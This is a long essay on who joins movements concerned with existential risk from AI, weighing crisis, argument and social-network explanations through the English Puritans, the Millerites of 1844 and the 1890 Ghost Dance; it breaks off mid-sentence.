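# Who joins movements about existential risk from AI, and why

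## The question and the competing explanations

Some people believe that artificial intelligence (AI) poses an existential risk, meaning that it could drive humanity extinct or permanently and drastically reduce its prospects. Fewer people join groups that act on this belief. Members donate to AI safety research, change careers to work on it, lobby governments, or protest against the companies that build the most advanced systems.

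Writers have depicted robot uprisings since Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* in 1920, and since the 2000s the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has publicly argued that a machine far more intelligent than people would by default wipe them out in pursuit of its own goals. Yet for years, most people who took this risk seriously belonged to a few small communities. These included the rationalist community, the network around the website LessWrong, which started in 2009, and effective altruism, a movement of mostly young, university-educated people who use evidence and calculation to find ways of doing the most good. In 2026, sign-ups to the protest groups jumped. Why did so few people respond for so long, why did these people respond, and what changed?

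It is hard to explain who joins these movements partly because concern and membership may have different causes. Concern is the belief that AI might end humanity, which a person might report to a pollster. Membership is giving time, money or a career to a group that acts on that belief. Concern takes little effort and can be widespread without much consequence, while membership requires a commitment and is usually rare. An explanation that works well for concern can fail completely for membership, because it doesn't explain why most concerned people don't join.

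### Three accounts of who joins and when

In the *crisis-reaction account*, people join movements in response to a shock. A war, a depression or a rapid technical change takes something away from a group, such as income, standing or confidence that the world makes sense. Its members grow anxious, and the ideas they were raised on no longer help. They take up a doctrine that names the source of the trouble and gives them something to do, because it brings relief. If this is right, joiners should come disproportionately from the people the shock hit hardest, and joining should rise after shocks whether or not anybody has produced a new argument. Sociologists also speak of relative deprivation, the gap between what a group has and what it thinks it should have, often because it had it before. On this version, a declining elite may supply more recruits than the long-term poor. If people join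 for relief from anxiety, the particular claims of the doctrine hardly matter, and similarly unsettled people should scatter across several doctrines.

On the *content-based account*, people who hear the movement's arguments accept them if they fit what they already know and value, how they are used to thinking, and what they stand to gain or lose. Joiners should therefore resemble one another in beliefs and training before they meet the movement, and their numbers should grow when new evidence appears or an old argument reaches a receptive new audience. The fit may or may not have anything to do with whether the idea is true. A programmer may find AI risk plausible because she knows how often software does something its makers never intended, which is relevant evidence. She may also like the idea simply because it makes her own profession the most important in history.

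In the *network account*, people join because a friend or colleague who already belongs brings them along. The newcomer likes the people, spends more time with them and less with anyone who might talk him out of it, and comes to share their opinions along the way, sometimes quite late. If this is right, joiners should have ties to earlier joiners, and equally convinced people without such ties should not join. Growth should spread outward from existing clusters and speed up when organisers work at recruiting. This is nearly the opposite of the crisis account, in which the joiner is cut loose from society. Biggs, an Oxford sociologist, tested the idea on a survey of students from the era of the American civil rights protests. He counts the argument that social integration, rather than disintegration, fosters participation among the more prominent ones in research on movements.

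### The English Puritans: doctrine or disorder

Scholars have explained the English Puritans in both of the first two ways. The Puritans were sixteenth- and seventeenth-century Protestants who followed John Calvin's theology and wanted a more thorough reform of the Church of England. In *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* (1904–05), the German sociologist Max Weber asked why such believers took so well to methodical, disciplined business. Calvin taught that God had already chosen whom to save, and that believers could neither change the choice nor be sure of it. This uncertainty was hard to live with, and in time Puritan teaching softened it. As Wuthnow summarises Weber's argument in *Weberian Themes*, believers came to treat the results of disciplined work in a calling as a sign of their salvation. A tradesman who worked hard and spent little on himself could see his prosperity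 as evidence that God had chosen him.

Weber called this relation *elective affinity*, the mutual attraction between a set of ideas and the way of life of a social group. The doctrine suited people who already lived by regular work and calculation, and it reinforced those habits. But he called it foolish to maintain that the spirit of capitalism could have arisen only through the Reformation.

In *The Revolution of the Saints* (1965), the political theorist Michael Walzer explained the Puritans as a product of the disorder of their time. He was arguing against the Marxists, who saw them as the product of a new economic order growing up inside feudal society. The Puritans who interested him were ministers, intellectuals and gentlemen who wanted to create a new government and a new society. Taggart (2020), in *Michael Walzer's The Revolution Of The Saints*, describes what Walzer thought was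 dissolving around them in the decades before and after 1600: a universe and a society arranged in fixed ranks, the idea of the kingdom as one body, and the patriarchal family. Some of these Puritans had lived in exile, and many had moved up or down in the world. They felt unsettled, and Puritan discipline gave them a way to master themselves and then to try to master the changing world around them.

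Weber and Walzer both describe anxious men who become disciplined, so Puritan diaries will not decide between their explanations. Weber thinks the doctrine causes the anxiety, so that even a believer in a perfectly stable village would feel it, while Walzer thinks social disorder causes the anxiety and the doctrine cures it. Walzer's explanation therefore requires that unsettled people became Puritans more often than their settled neighbours, while Weber's requires that the creed was associated with a certain way of working whether or not the neighbourhood was in turmoil.

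Scholars also disagree about whether Puritanism fit capitalism. Walzer thought the two were basically incompatible. He argued that the covenant binding Puritans to God and to one another was based on the expectation that members would sin and had to watch each other, whereas a commercial contract depends on good faith. The sociologist David Zaret argued nearly the opposite in *The Heavenly Contract*, which Wuthnow reviews. He held that the covenant made sense to ordinary believers because it resembled the contracts they knew from finance and trade. Their disagreement shows that "fit" is a loose notion, so anyone who uses it to explain who joins a movement ought to say what would count as a poor fit before looking at who joined.

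Both readings have been criticized. David Little (1966), in *Max Weber Revisited*, objected that Walzer had no scholarly reason to leave the radical wing of Puritanism out of his study, and had to leave it out to sustain his thesis. If Little was right, Walzer chose the joiners who fit his explanation, a mistake anybody can make with a movement that has several wings. Little saw the Puritans as products of a special kind of order, made up of voluntary congregations governed by consent. Wuthnow argues against Weber that an affinity does not explain why a particular idea takes hold in a particular place, and that the proposed links are often psychological guesses, such as the suggestion that soldiers believe in fate because they risk an early death.

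Mary Fulbrook's comparison of three Protestant movements, which Wuthnow also reviews, is harder to reconcile with Weber's account. The English Puritans and the Pietists of Württemberg and Prussia held much the same theology, but the Puritans turned against absolute monarchy, the Prussian Pietists supported it, and those in Württemberg stayed politically passive. Fulbrook traced the difference to the obstacles each movement met and the allies it could find, and she found no straightforward effect of social class either. She was explaining what believers did politically, and it would be a stretch to apply her findings to who became a believer. Still, her comparison means that knowing what people believe may not be enough to predict what they will do together.

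### Friends before beliefs

Neither Weber nor Walzer explains how one particular clerk, and not his brother, became a Puritan. The usual starting point for that kind of question is *Becoming a World-Saver* (Lofland and Stark, 1965), a study of a tiny religious group on the American West Coast, the local followers of a Korean who proclaimed himself "Lord of the Second Advent". Members believed that God would restore the world to Eden by 1967. The group's missionary, a former professor known by the pseudonym Miss Lee, made only five fully committed converts in her first two years. By the end of 1964 there were more than 150 adherents.

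Lofland and Stark counted 21 converts by mid-1963, had complete information on 15 of them, and found that all 15 met seven conditions. Each had suffered long and acute tension, tended to see problems in religious terms, and had looked for new religious answers. Each met the group at a turning point, such as a failed examination, a bankruptcy or a move to a strange town. Each formed an emotional bond with a member and had no outside attachment strong enough to keep them from joining. Those who went on to devote their lives to the cause also had daily contact with people who had already done so.

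The list draws on all three accounts. Tension and the turning point belong to the crisis account, the religious outlook and the seeking to the content account, and the rest to the network account. The evidence on personal ties is the most striking. The first recruit was a housewife. Two of her neighbours followed her, then one neighbour's husband, then his friend from the plywood factory. Several of them liked the group's members well before they accepted its doctrine. Miss Lee recalled that during her own conversion in Korea she could not agree with the message intellectually but already felt at one with the group. Lofland and Stark concluded that final conversion meant "coming to accept the opinions of one's friends". Ties outside the group could also draw people away from it. A newly married student had begun to espouse the doctrine, but his wife could not accept it. One night he announced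 in tears that he was giving the group up, though he still thought the message was probably true.

Lofland and Stark also separated *verbal converts*, who sincerely professed the belief but did not act on it, from *total converts*, who put their lives at the group's disposal. This distinction is close to the one between concern and membership. The first American recruits stayed verbal converts for many months, until Miss Lee moved in with two of them, within a few dozen yards of two others.

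Lofland and Stark's model is based on only 15 people, which limits what it can prove. Its weakest part is probably the tension. Lofland and Stark admitted that the converts' troubles did not differ in kind from those of many people in the general population, and that plenty of others suffer worse. A condition that so many non-joiners meet does little to pick out the joiners. Much of the evidence for the tension also comes from converts looking back. McKinnon points out that people continually reconstruct their life stories and that religious conversion brings on an especially sharp reconstruction. Converts who believe they have found the truth have good reason to remember the years before it as miserable. *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model* (Snow and Phillips, 1980) called the scheme the most refined and widely cited one in the sociology of conversion, but reassessed it critically. Breschel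 reports that Lofland maintained it was never meant for wider application and only showed how one might build a model for a particular movement.

The emphasis on social ties has been applied more widely than the full list. Snow, Zurcher and Ekland-Olson (1980) extended it beyond religious conversion in *Social Networks and Social Movements*. Earlier research had used individuals' psychology and motives to explain why some people join and others do not, and why some movements outgrow others. Snow and his colleagues looked to social networks instead, reasoning that two people with the same motives can have very different chances of being asked to join.

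Lofland and Stark concluded that the group had few if any advantages over other unusual religious groups; its members were simply on the scene and able to make their pitch. They hoped to discourage people from assuming a deep connection between a world view and those who hold it. The network account therefore implies, as the crisis account does, that a different doctrine would have attracted members just as well, and only the content-based account implies otherwise.

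### The leading crisis account of AI fear

The most developed crisis account of fear of AI is Ben Landau-Taylor's essay *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, published in Palladium in April 2026. He asks why so many people in modern Western societies, one generation after another, have been convinced that technology is about to destroy civilisation. He finds no such fears in the 1770s, when industrialisation was beginning, and only the "coal question" in the later nineteenth century, a worry among intellectuals that supplies would run out, which hardly affected the public. He argues that the fears arrived abruptly after the First World War. By his reckoning, that war killed no larger a share of people than earlier wars between great powers. But many Europeans had believed that humanity was progressing beyond such things, so the war destroyed their view of the world, and afterwards nearly every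 thinker and pundit worried that ever more powerful weapons would end civilisation. After the Second World War, people began to expect a specific technology to do it within their own lifetimes.

In his telling, a lasting demand for stories of technological doom followed, and a succession of stories has met it. Stories of nuclear blast gave way to fallout and then nuclear winter, overpopulation and pollution gave way to global warming, and AI became the latest after ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Intellectuals first describe a danger that would be fatal at some conceivable extreme, usually with sound logic. Some of them then vividly describe it happening within a decade or two, on looser assumptions, and activists, journalists and novelists repeat the story to the public without the caveats. People wait about 20 or 30 years for each apocalypse and then lose interest. If the wait for AI began in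 2022, popular interest should fade between about 2042 and 2052.

Landau-Taylor also criticizes the forecasts. He thinks predictions of imminent superintelligence leap from "possible in principle" to "soon", and that the quantitative models behind them make a feeling shared by experts look more rigorous than it is. His history could still be right, but he chose his cases as a critic would, from apocalypses that have not happened. The figure of 20 or 30 years is an impression from a handful of examples.

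The larger problem is that a demand that has existed across the West since 1918 cannot by itself explain why a few thousand people responded to the AI story in 2010 and many more in 2026, or why programmers responded and their relatives did not. He partly concedes this when he discusses stories that never caught on, such as self-replicating nanomachines and accidents in particle accelerators. They failed, he suggests, partly because they did not fit the idea of industrial civilisation destroyed by its own hubris, and partly because the most competent activists chose other causes. Those reasons concern the stories' content and organisers, so even here the crisis supplies an audience, and something else has to determine which story the audience gets and who acts on it.

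### How to tell the accounts apart

The most useful test compares joiners with similar people who did not join. Doug McAdam, an American sociologist, did this in 1986 for Freedom Summer, the 1964 campaign that sent volunteers to Mississippi to work for Black civil rights. He compared the application forms of 720 people who went with those of 241 who applied but did not show up. All of them had believed in the cause strongly enough to apply for something dangerous. Those who went belonged to more organisations, had done more civil rights work before, and had more and stronger ties to other participants. McAdam reported in his 1988 book, quoted in Milan's *Activism and social linkages* (2017), that the volunteers were not appreciably more committed than the no-shows.

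If McAdam had interviewed only the 720 people who went to Mississippi, he would have met idealistic young people and might well have concluded that idealism sent them there. Comparing them with the no-shows revealed that this would have been a mistake. His model still includes belief. Strong identification with a movement's values disposes a person to take part, and past activism and supportive networks then pull the person in. Because everyone in his sample already held the belief, the design explains why people join a movement but not why they become concerned in the first place. *Rethinking Recruitment to High-Risk/Cost Activism* (2006) tested the model on Nicaragua Exchange, an American solidarity organisation of the 1980s. It confirmed the importance of personal ties but cast doubt on whether biographical availability, meaning freedom from commitments such as a job or a family, made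 much difference.

The timing of joining can also help distinguish these explanations. A rise after a war or a wave of layoffs, when nobody has said anything new about the danger, supports the crisis account. A rise after a new argument or finding, mainly among people who paid attention to it, supports the content-based account. A rise after a recruiting drive, in the places where the recruiters were, supports the network account. Dates for individual joiners are useful here because a movement's yearly totals can rise for several reasons at once.

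The remaining test compares groups that faced the same event but held different prior beliefs. If two professions stand to lose equally many jobs to AI but only one comes to fear human extinction, the threat to jobs cannot be the whole explanation. The next step is to compare what members of each profession believed and whom they knew beforehand.

Shocks and arguments mostly arrive together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Sociologists call a dramatic, publicised event that turns a distant risk into an urgent complaint a *suddenly imposed grievance*, and such an event nearly always gives people new information as well. A chatbot that writes competent prose is a shock to people who write for a living, but it is also evidence that AI is advancing faster than most of them had assumed. If a copywriter begins to worry about extinction in the month she loses her clients, it is hard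 to tell whether the loss unsettled her or taught her something about AI. The same difficulty applies to Landau-Taylor's founding case, the First World War. He writes that its weapons let people reason, correctly, that future wars would bring still more destructive ones, so the war informed people as well as traumatising them.

Nobody can fully separate the effect of evidence from the effect of personal loss, but some comparisons help. One is between people who suffered a loss that taught them nothing about AI and people who learned a great deal about AI and lost nothing. If evidence moves people, specialists who had already seen it should react less when it becomes public. People who have learned about a particular danger should also worry about that danger, while people who are merely unsettled should be open to many alarming ideas, including contradictory ones.

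### Why the origin of a belief does not settle its truth

People often try to discredit a belief by pointing to its irrational origins, which the historian Thomas Moynihan calls genealogical undermining in *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*. His example is the German philosopher Karl Löwith, who argued in 1949 that the modern idea of progress was illegitimate because it was only a secular version of the Christian expectation that the world would end. Hans Blumenberg replied in 1964 that progress was a new idea, which had filled the place left empty when the promised end failed to arrive. Moynihan takes a view similar to Blumenberg's of the AI debate. He finds real echoes of Christian theology in it, for instance between fears of an unaligned superintelligence and late medieval worries about a God free of every restraint. He thinks these inheritances may distort how people frame the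 risk, but he does not think they show that the risk is unreal.

A true belief stays true even if a person picked it up from a friend, in a panic, or because it flatters her. But if she would have come to believe in a danger whatever the facts were, her conviction gives other people no evidence of it. That removes one reason for believing in the danger without adding a reason against it. The same reasoning applies to people who dismiss the danger because their friends do or because their salaries depend on it. Landau-Taylor, who doubts the forecasts, and Moynihan, who takes the risk seriously, agree on this. Landau-Taylor also grants that each prediction of doom has its own reasoning, which people should judge apart from the pattern.

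## The Millerites, who expected the world to end in 1844

William Miller was a prosperous farmer in Low Hampton, New York. As a young man he gave up his family's Baptist faith for deism, the belief in a creator who does not reveal himself. After fighting in the War of 1812 he went back to the Baptists and searched the Bible for answers to sceptics like his former self. By 1818, according to American Heritage's *When Hereafter Was Now*, he believed that Christ would soon return, and by 1823 he had concluded that it would happen no later than 1843. He first spoke about it in public in 1831.

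Historians have had trouble finding the poor among his followers, the Millerites, who had seemed a perfect example of the crisis-reaction account. Adventism is the family of churches that grew out of Miller's movement, and Elmer Clark, an influential American writer on sects, called it the typical cult of the "disinherited and suffering poor".

### The calculation

Miller started from a verse in the Book of Daniel (8:14), which gives 2,300 days until the cleansing of "the sanctuary". He took the sanctuary to be the earth, and its cleansing to be the fire that would accompany Christ's return. He also followed an old rule among Protestant interpreters that a day in prophecy stands for a year, so he read the 2,300 days as 2,300 years.

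Miller took his starting date from another prophecy, in Daniel 9, which allots seventy weeks to the period that begins with a command to rebuild Jerusalem. He identified this command with a decree of the Persian king Artaxerxes I in 457 BC. Seventy weeks are 490 days, which he read as 490 years, and 490 minus 457 is 33, a traditional date for the crucifixion, so the rule of counting a day as a year seemed to have worked once already. Miller assumed that the seventy weeks and the 2,300 days began together, subtracted 457 from 2,300, and got 1843. He also calculated from other events, such as the rise of the papacy and Napoleon's overthrow of the Pope, and the historian Heath (2012) notes that he kept arriving at the same year. Since Miller could choose which events to count from, the agreement was weaker evidence than it looked.

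Miller expected the world to end between 21 March 1843 and 21 March 1844. When that year passed, the movement stalled until August 1844, when Samuel Snow presented a correction at a camp meeting in Exeter, New Hampshire. Miller had subtracted 457 from 2,300 to get 1843, but the calendar has no year zero, so 2,300 full years from any day in 457 BC end in 1844. Snow chose 22 October because, by his reckoning, it was the Day of Atonement, the day in the seventh month of the Jewish year when the high priest used to cleanse the temple.

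Miller accepted the date of 22 October only on 6 October. Linden's *Millerism* describes thousands of believers closing their shops or quitting their jobs, and farmers in some places leaving crops in the fields. The leaders stopped taking donations because they believed nobody would need money any more. After the day passed, in what became known as the Great Disappointment, most Millerites gave up their beliefs, according to *A Feast of Reason* (2024). A minority set new dates or decided that something else had happened on 22 October, and one such group became the Seventh-day Adventists.

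### How Himes spread it

For most of the 1830s Miller had a small following around his home. GBH's *Maybe You Noticed the World Didn't End in 1844* (2015) dates the movement's rapid growth to his partnership with Joshua Himes, a Boston pastor and abolitionist whom he met in late 1839. Himes had run campaigns before, and he organised general conferences, newspapers, pamphlets, and camp meetings under an enormous tent. According to Christian History Institute's *American Adventism*, he also gave Miller a large chart for showing his calculations to audiences.

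*Apocalypse Now & Then*, from the American history programme BackStory, counts nearly 50 Millerite newspapers and some five million pieces of literature, one for every four people in the country. It estimates that around 100,000 people joined, but it is not obvious what joining meant, because for most of this period a Millerite could remain a Baptist or a Methodist. Linden says more loosely that the movement aroused the interest of over 100,000 Christians, many of whom were probably concerned but did not join.

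Individual believers carried Millerism to new places. *A New Perspective on the Burned-Over District* (Rowe, 1978) mapped the movement in New York State from an index of letters that followers sent to Miller and to the three main Millerite journals. It found Millerism in 160 places, more than twice as many as an earlier map had shown. The movement spread north and west from Low Hampton between 1831 and 1839, then through New England until 1843, and after that mainly westward. One early convert, Isaac Fuller, moved to Chautauqua County in the far west of the state in 1833 and accounts for five of the 16 western towns that Rowe found in the first decade. The network account would predict this pattern, but letters to Miller are bound to cluster where Miller and his friends had been.

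### The disaster explanation

Some scholars explain Millerism as a response to hardship in upstate New York and New England. In 1927 Reuben Harkness, who wrote the first extensive academic study of the Millerites, argued that they were poor and oppressed people responding to the Panic of 1837, a financial collapse that began a long depression. The best-known version of the crisis account is *Crucible of the Millennium* (1986), by the political scientist Michael Barkun. According to Land's summary in *The Historians and the Millerites* (1994), Barkun listed floods in 1811, outbreaks of spotted fever and meningitis in 1813, the cold "year without a summer" of 1816, more floods in 1826 and 1830, and cholera in 1832. Depressions followed in 1837 and 1839, while commercial agriculture was making hill farms untenable and pushing rural people west.

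Barkun argued that such repeated blows taught people to see calamity as the normal condition of the world, which made Miller's message plausible. He treated Millerism and the utopian communities of the same years as two ways of coping with collective stress. The communities followed different teachers, among them the socialist Robert Owen and the Shaker founder Ann Lee. The crisis account predicts that unsettled people will turn to several different doctrines, so the existence of these communities supports it.

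Jackson (2023), in *All the World Will Burn*, adds ecological damage to the list. The Erie Canal, completed in 1825, and the industry that followed it brought deforestation and poisoned groundwater. She thinks Miller drew his descriptions of burning mountains and dried-up rivers partly from what his generation had seen. That may explain his imagery, but it does little to explain which of his listeners believed him.

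The timing only partly supports the crisis account. Miller reached his conclusion nearly twenty years before the Panic of 1837, though soon after a war and the cold summer of 1816. The movement's large growth came during the depression but also after Himes took over the publicity, so we cannot tell from the yearly totals how much each contributed. Rowe's map helps a little, because it shows low Millerite activity in New York State from 1840 to 1842, when the depression was still on. He attributes this to the movement's focus on New England at the time. If hardship had been enough, the movement should have grown in upstate New York before the preachers returned.

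The list of disasters is also weak evidence, because one could compile a similar list of floods and fevers over two decades for most farming regions. Showing that the disasters mattered would require comparing the number of Millerites in towns they struck with the number in similar towns that escaped.

### A method that evangelicals already used

Miller approached the Bible "rationally", in the words of *A Feast of Reason*, and took it to be clear, literal and true. He thought a patient ordinary reader could work out what it meant. Few American evangelicals in the 1830s would have objected to that. The Finnish scholar Kai Arasola, whose work Land describes, regarded Millerism as the "logical outcome" of historicism, the practice of matching biblical prophecies to dated historical events. Historicism had dominated Protestant interpretation for three hundred years. Whitney Cross, who wrote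 the standard 1950 history of revivals in western New York, concluded that the Millerites simply took the basic assumptions of conservative Protestants more literally and consistently than their neighbours did.

The strongest evidence for the content-based account is that other people using the same method got similar answers. Land cites the historian Clyde Hewitt's count of at least fifty other biblical interpreters, on both sides of the Atlantic, who expected the Second Coming between 1843 and 1847. Floods in Vermont cannot have influenced the interpreters in Britain. The crisis account could still explain the interest in prophecy, since both countries had lived through the Napoleonic Wars, and Linden says the study of such prophecies became popular in both afterward. But the wars might not explain why so many interpreters arrived at similar dates.

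Snow's conversion depended on both an argument and a family tie. He had been an agent for an atheist newspaper until 1839, when he read a copy of Miller's lectures that his brother had bought. Heath thinks Miller's systematic calculation impressed many converts, in a country fascinated by numbers. In *Arguing the Apocalypse*, O'Leary explains the appeal of such movements in general by their rhetoric. According to a review on *The Long View*, he starts from the observation that no single cause lies behind all of them, though people everywhere talk about the end of the world in much the same way.

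But the method was too common to distinguish the Millerites. Linden remarks that most evangelicals expected Christ's return and only an insignificant fraction would accept a fixed time for it. Many followed the evangelist Charles Finney, who taught that Christ would come only after preaching and social reform had brought about the millennium, the thousand years of blessedness promised in the Bible. Miller said the world would never be converted and that Christ had to come before the millennium. The historian Ruth Alden Doan argues that American religion was then moving toward Finney's kind of gradual change, which would explain why Miller's views caused such an outcry among people who shared so many of his premises. A better explanation based on the content of Miller's teaching would be that he won over the evangelicals who still expected God to intervene suddenly. This is plausible, but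 it needs evidence of what converts believed before they heard him.

### Were they poorer than their neighbours?

Modern studies mostly find that the Millerites were much like other people. In *The Disappointed*, a collection of essays edited by Ronald Numbers and Jonathan Butler, David Rowe wrote that Millerites are fascinating "because they were so like their neighbors". Barkun emphasised disaster, but he agreed. Land reports that Barkun found the Millerites largely middle-class and associated with urbanised, economically developed areas. Barkun's thesis is therefore about the stress of a whole society and does not require that Millerites suffered more than other people.

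Nobody has a membership list for the Millerites of 1844, and a study that relies on letters and newspapers will over-represent the people who wrote them. Enslaved people, for instance, rarely appear in these sources. Baker finds in *The Year of Jubilee is Come* that historians have almost completely ignored the Black Americans, enslaved and free, who accepted Miller's teaching.

The best numbers concern a later and smaller group, subscribers to the Adventist paper *Review and Herald* around 1860. Graybill, in *Millenarians and Money*, found the names of 632 of them in an old account book, under clippings pasted in by Ellen White, a founder of Seventh-day Adventism. He traced 100 of them in the 1860 census and ranked each household by wealth within its own township or village. Fifty-eight were in the upper half and 42 in the lower half. If Adventists had been exactly as rich as their neighbours,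 chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in eight. The figures therefore do not show that Adventists were richer, but they make it unlikely that most were poor.

The occupations differ more sharply. Farmers headed 78 percent of the Adventist households, against 38 percent in Michigan, where most of the sample lived. Only five of the 100 were labourers, against 31 percent in the state. Graybill suggests that employers would not hire Adventists because they refused to work on Saturdays, giving former labourers a strong motive to start working for themselves. If so, the belief shaped the occupation, and counting occupations after people have joined can mislead anyone who wants to know why they joined.

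Graybill tested for the obvious biases. The paper cost two dollars a year, more than a day's wages for a labourer, but poor believers got it free. Poor people also moved house more often, which makes them harder to find in a census, though he saw no sign that this had distorted his sample. Two limits are more serious. His subjects had kept or acquired the faith after 1844, when most Millerites had dropped it, and 16 years is long enough for a family to gain or lose a farm. Comparing people within a township is otherwise the right approach, and it shows that belief in the end of the world was not especially common among the poor, at least in this branch. It does not show whether these families had been hit harder than others in 1837.

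Miller's early supporters came mostly from the Baptists, the Methodists and a denomination that called itself the Christians, with some Presbyterians. By 1843 the churches were turning against them, and Taylor, in *Origins of Millerite Separatism*, reports that most withdrew from their congregations in the months after the Millerite preacher Charles Fitch gave a sermon calling on them to leave. Their church membership suggests that they had not been cut off from society.

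### The charge of madness

Opponents had a simpler explanation, that the Millerites were going mad. In his report for 1843, Samuel Woodward, who ran the state asylum at Worcester, Massachusetts, blamed Millerism for 15 of the 28 cases he attributed to religion, and for nearly 7 percent of all admissions. Amariah Brigham, head of the asylum at Utica, New York, considered it a greater threat to public health than yellow fever or cholera. He blamed the harm mainly on the sleep that excitable people lost by sitting up at meetings night after night.

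Numbers and Numbers (1993), in *Millerism and Madness*, checked the claim against the annual reports of some two dozen asylums and the clinical records of three. They found at least 170 patients in the middle third of the century whose doctors had attributed their illness to Millerism. Among 100,000 followers, that is fewer than two in a thousand. The figure is a rough minimum, because many disturbed people never entered an asylum and some superintendents recorded no causes. But not all the patients were Millerites. Woodward described both ecstatic believers and unconverted people who had made themselves ill with dread that Miller might be right. The failure of the prophecy in October 1844 seems to have had little effect on admissions at the two asylums where they could check. They concluded that Millerites were no more prone to mental illness than their neighbours.

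A doctor's entry under "cause" was weak evidence in any case. Someone who broke down in New England in 1843 was likely to talk about the end of the world because the subject was widely discussed, and doctors of the time expected religious excitement to cause insanity. The study *Religion and insanity in America from colonial times to 1900* found that opponents of revivals used the idea of religious insanity to discredit movements such as Millerism.

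Stories about the Millerites outlasted the diagnosis of insanity. In 1924 Clara Endicott Sears published *Days of Delusion*, full of Millerites who gave away their property and waited for Christ in white "ascension robes". She collected many of these stories by advertising in newspapers, eighty years after the event. Textbooks repeated them for decades, and Jackson still mentions the robes. The Adventist editor Francis Nichol attacked the stories in 1944 and persuaded most historians, although Land cites a later scholar who thought Nichol sometimes deliberately misread his evidence. Both sides cared about the believers' sanity because they thought it was evidence about whether the belief was true. But Miller's critics could have shown he was wrong about 1844 from his arithmetic and his choice of starting dates, whether or not his followers were sane.

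### A shared crisis and a small minority

The 1840 census counted about 4.7 million people in New York and New England, so even if all 100,000 Millerites had lived there, they would have been about one person in 47. Most of the others had lived through the same depression, and a large share were Protestants who read the same Bible and expected Christ to return some day. Neither the hardship nor the method of interpretation can therefore explain much about who converted, though either may have been necessary. Rowe's letters suggest that having a Millerite preacher or neighbour nearby mattered a good deal, but they come from people who had already responded.

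Church records might provide more evidence. Baptist associations and congregations in New York kept minutes through these years, and Rowe used some of them. Members of a congregation that split over Miller in 1843 had heard the same sermons and faced the same prices for their crops. Researchers could look up those who left and those who stayed in the 1840 census, and identify their relatives in the congregation. This would come close to McAdam's comparison of volunteers with no-shows.

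## The Ghost Dance of 1890, which some tribes took up and others refused

Historians can name many people who accepted William Miller's message, but very few who heard it and rejected it. The Ghost Dance, a religion that spread among Native Americans in the western United States from 1889, left a better record, because whole tribes accepted or refused it. James Mooney, an ethnologist working for the federal government, spent 22 months in the field, visited about twenty tribes and joined in the dance. *The Ghost-dance religion and the Sioux outbreak of 1890* (1896), his book on the subject, covers the western peoples one by one and records which had taken it up, which had not, and often why.

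### What Wovoka taught

By 1889 the United States had confined most of the western tribes to reservations, and hunters had nearly wiped out the buffalo. Wovoka was a Northern Paiute, about 30 years old, who worked for a rancher in Mason Valley, Nevada. He told the ethnographer James Mooney that when "the sun died" he had fallen asleep and gone to heaven, where he saw God and all the people who had died long ago, happy and forever young. Mooney took this to be the solar eclipse of 1 January 1889. A neighbouring rancher recalled that Wovoka had been ill with a severe fever at the time.

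Wovoka said God had told him that his people must love one another, work, live in peace with the whites, and not lie or steal. If they did, they would rejoin their dead in a world without sickness or old age, and a dance God had given him would bring that day sooner. The dancers joined hands in a circle and sang for four nights, until the morning of the fifth day, and then bathed. On the Plains many fell into trances and met their dead relatives. Most believers expected the dead to return to a renewed earth full of game, but they disagreed about what would happen to the whites. In one Paiute version a flood would drown them, while some preachers thought they would share in the happiness.

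Much of this was familiar to the people who heard it. Coates notes in *The Mormons and the Ghost Dance* that many peoples already knew of shamans who returned from trances with messages about the return of the dead. Another Paiute prophet had started a similar dance in the same part of Nevada around 1870.

The doctrine changed how believers mourned. Plains mourners used to kill horses, burn tipis and gash their own flesh, but Wovoka told them not to cry for the dead. An Arapaho whose little boy had died told Mooney that he would not shoot any ponies. He said his people had done these things because they thought they would never see the dead again, "but now we know we shall all be united again."

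In 1889 a Bannock visitor brought news of the Ghost Dance to the Wind River reservation in Wyoming, where Shoshoni and Arapaho lived side by side. Five Shoshoni and an Arapaho went to Nevada to see for themselves. Wovoka told them that the dead would return in the autumn of 1891, and both peoples began to dance. When autumn passed, the Shoshoni decided that he had deceived them and stopped, but most of the Arapaho went on. Mooney thought the Arapaho were more spiritual by temperament and the Shoshoni more sceptical, but this explanation does little more than restate what happened.

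In *God's Red Son* (2017), the historian Louis Warren reads the religion as a way of living under the new conditions of wage work, schools and reservations. Mooney's evidence supports this reading in places. Wovoka's message to the Cheyenne and Arapaho in August 1891 told them not to refuse to work for the whites. An Arapaho who had attended the government boarding school at Carlisle, Pennsylvania, wrote it down in English. Delegates travelled much of the way to Nevada by train. According to *Native American Networks*, the Lakota (western Sioux) heard of the religion partly through letters from other reservations, which young people who had been to school read aloud or translated for their elders.

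Warren's reading fits Wovoka's letter better than it fits what some of Wovoka's followers believed. Kuwapi, a believer from the Rosebud reservation in South Dakota, said that the other world had no white people and that everyone there lived on buffalo and other wild game.

### The Lakota and Wounded Knee

The Lakota took up the dance after a run of disasters. They had signed away a large part of their land, the government had cut their rations, and their crops had almost completely failed for two years. Epidemics of measles, influenza and whooping cough had killed many of them. In late 1890 the government sent troops to the Lakota reservations. On 15 December Indian police killed the Hunkpapa leader Sitting Bull while trying to arrest him. On 29 December soldiers of the Seventh Cavalry were disarming a Lakota camp at Wounded Knee Creek when shooting broke out. The soldiers killed between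 250 and 300 people, many of them women and children.

Mooney thought the movement became hostile only where recent grievances had aggravated an old discontent, as among the Lakota. The Arapaho were its most active missionaries but did not fight anyone. Hardship may therefore explain the trouble in South Dakota better than it explains why people believed.

### Tribes that heard the news and did not dance

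The news spread among peoples who already visited one another. The Bannock and Shoshoni at Fort Hall, Idaho, lived between the Paiute and the Plains, at a junction of four railway lines. Almost every delegation from the east stopped there for the latest news and an interpreter. The network account would predict this, but many well-connected peoples never danced. The Mescalero Apache often visited the Kiowa and Comanche, who danced, but seem never to have taken it up themselves. Visiting Sioux told the Omaha and the Winnebago, who did not believe the story. The southern Ute ridiculed the idea that the dead would return.

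Mooney suggests that some peoples refused the dance because of what they already believed. In the Columbia basin most tribes followed Christian missionaries or local prophets. The Crow of Montana had a bad experience with a prophet of their own in 1887.

### Counting the tribes

Because some tribes refused the dance, researchers can test explanations of its spread with numbers. The sociologist Michael Carroll tried this in 1975 and linked acceptance of the dance to the recent loss of the buffalo and to social structure. *Hypothesis of demographic revitalization*, a chapter of the sociologist Russell Thornton's 1986 book *We Shall Live Again*, credits Brown with suggesting in 1976 that population loss probably explained the differences between tribes. Thornton developed that idea, reasoning that because the dance promised to bring back the dead, it would appeal most to peoples who had lost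 so many members that they might disappear.

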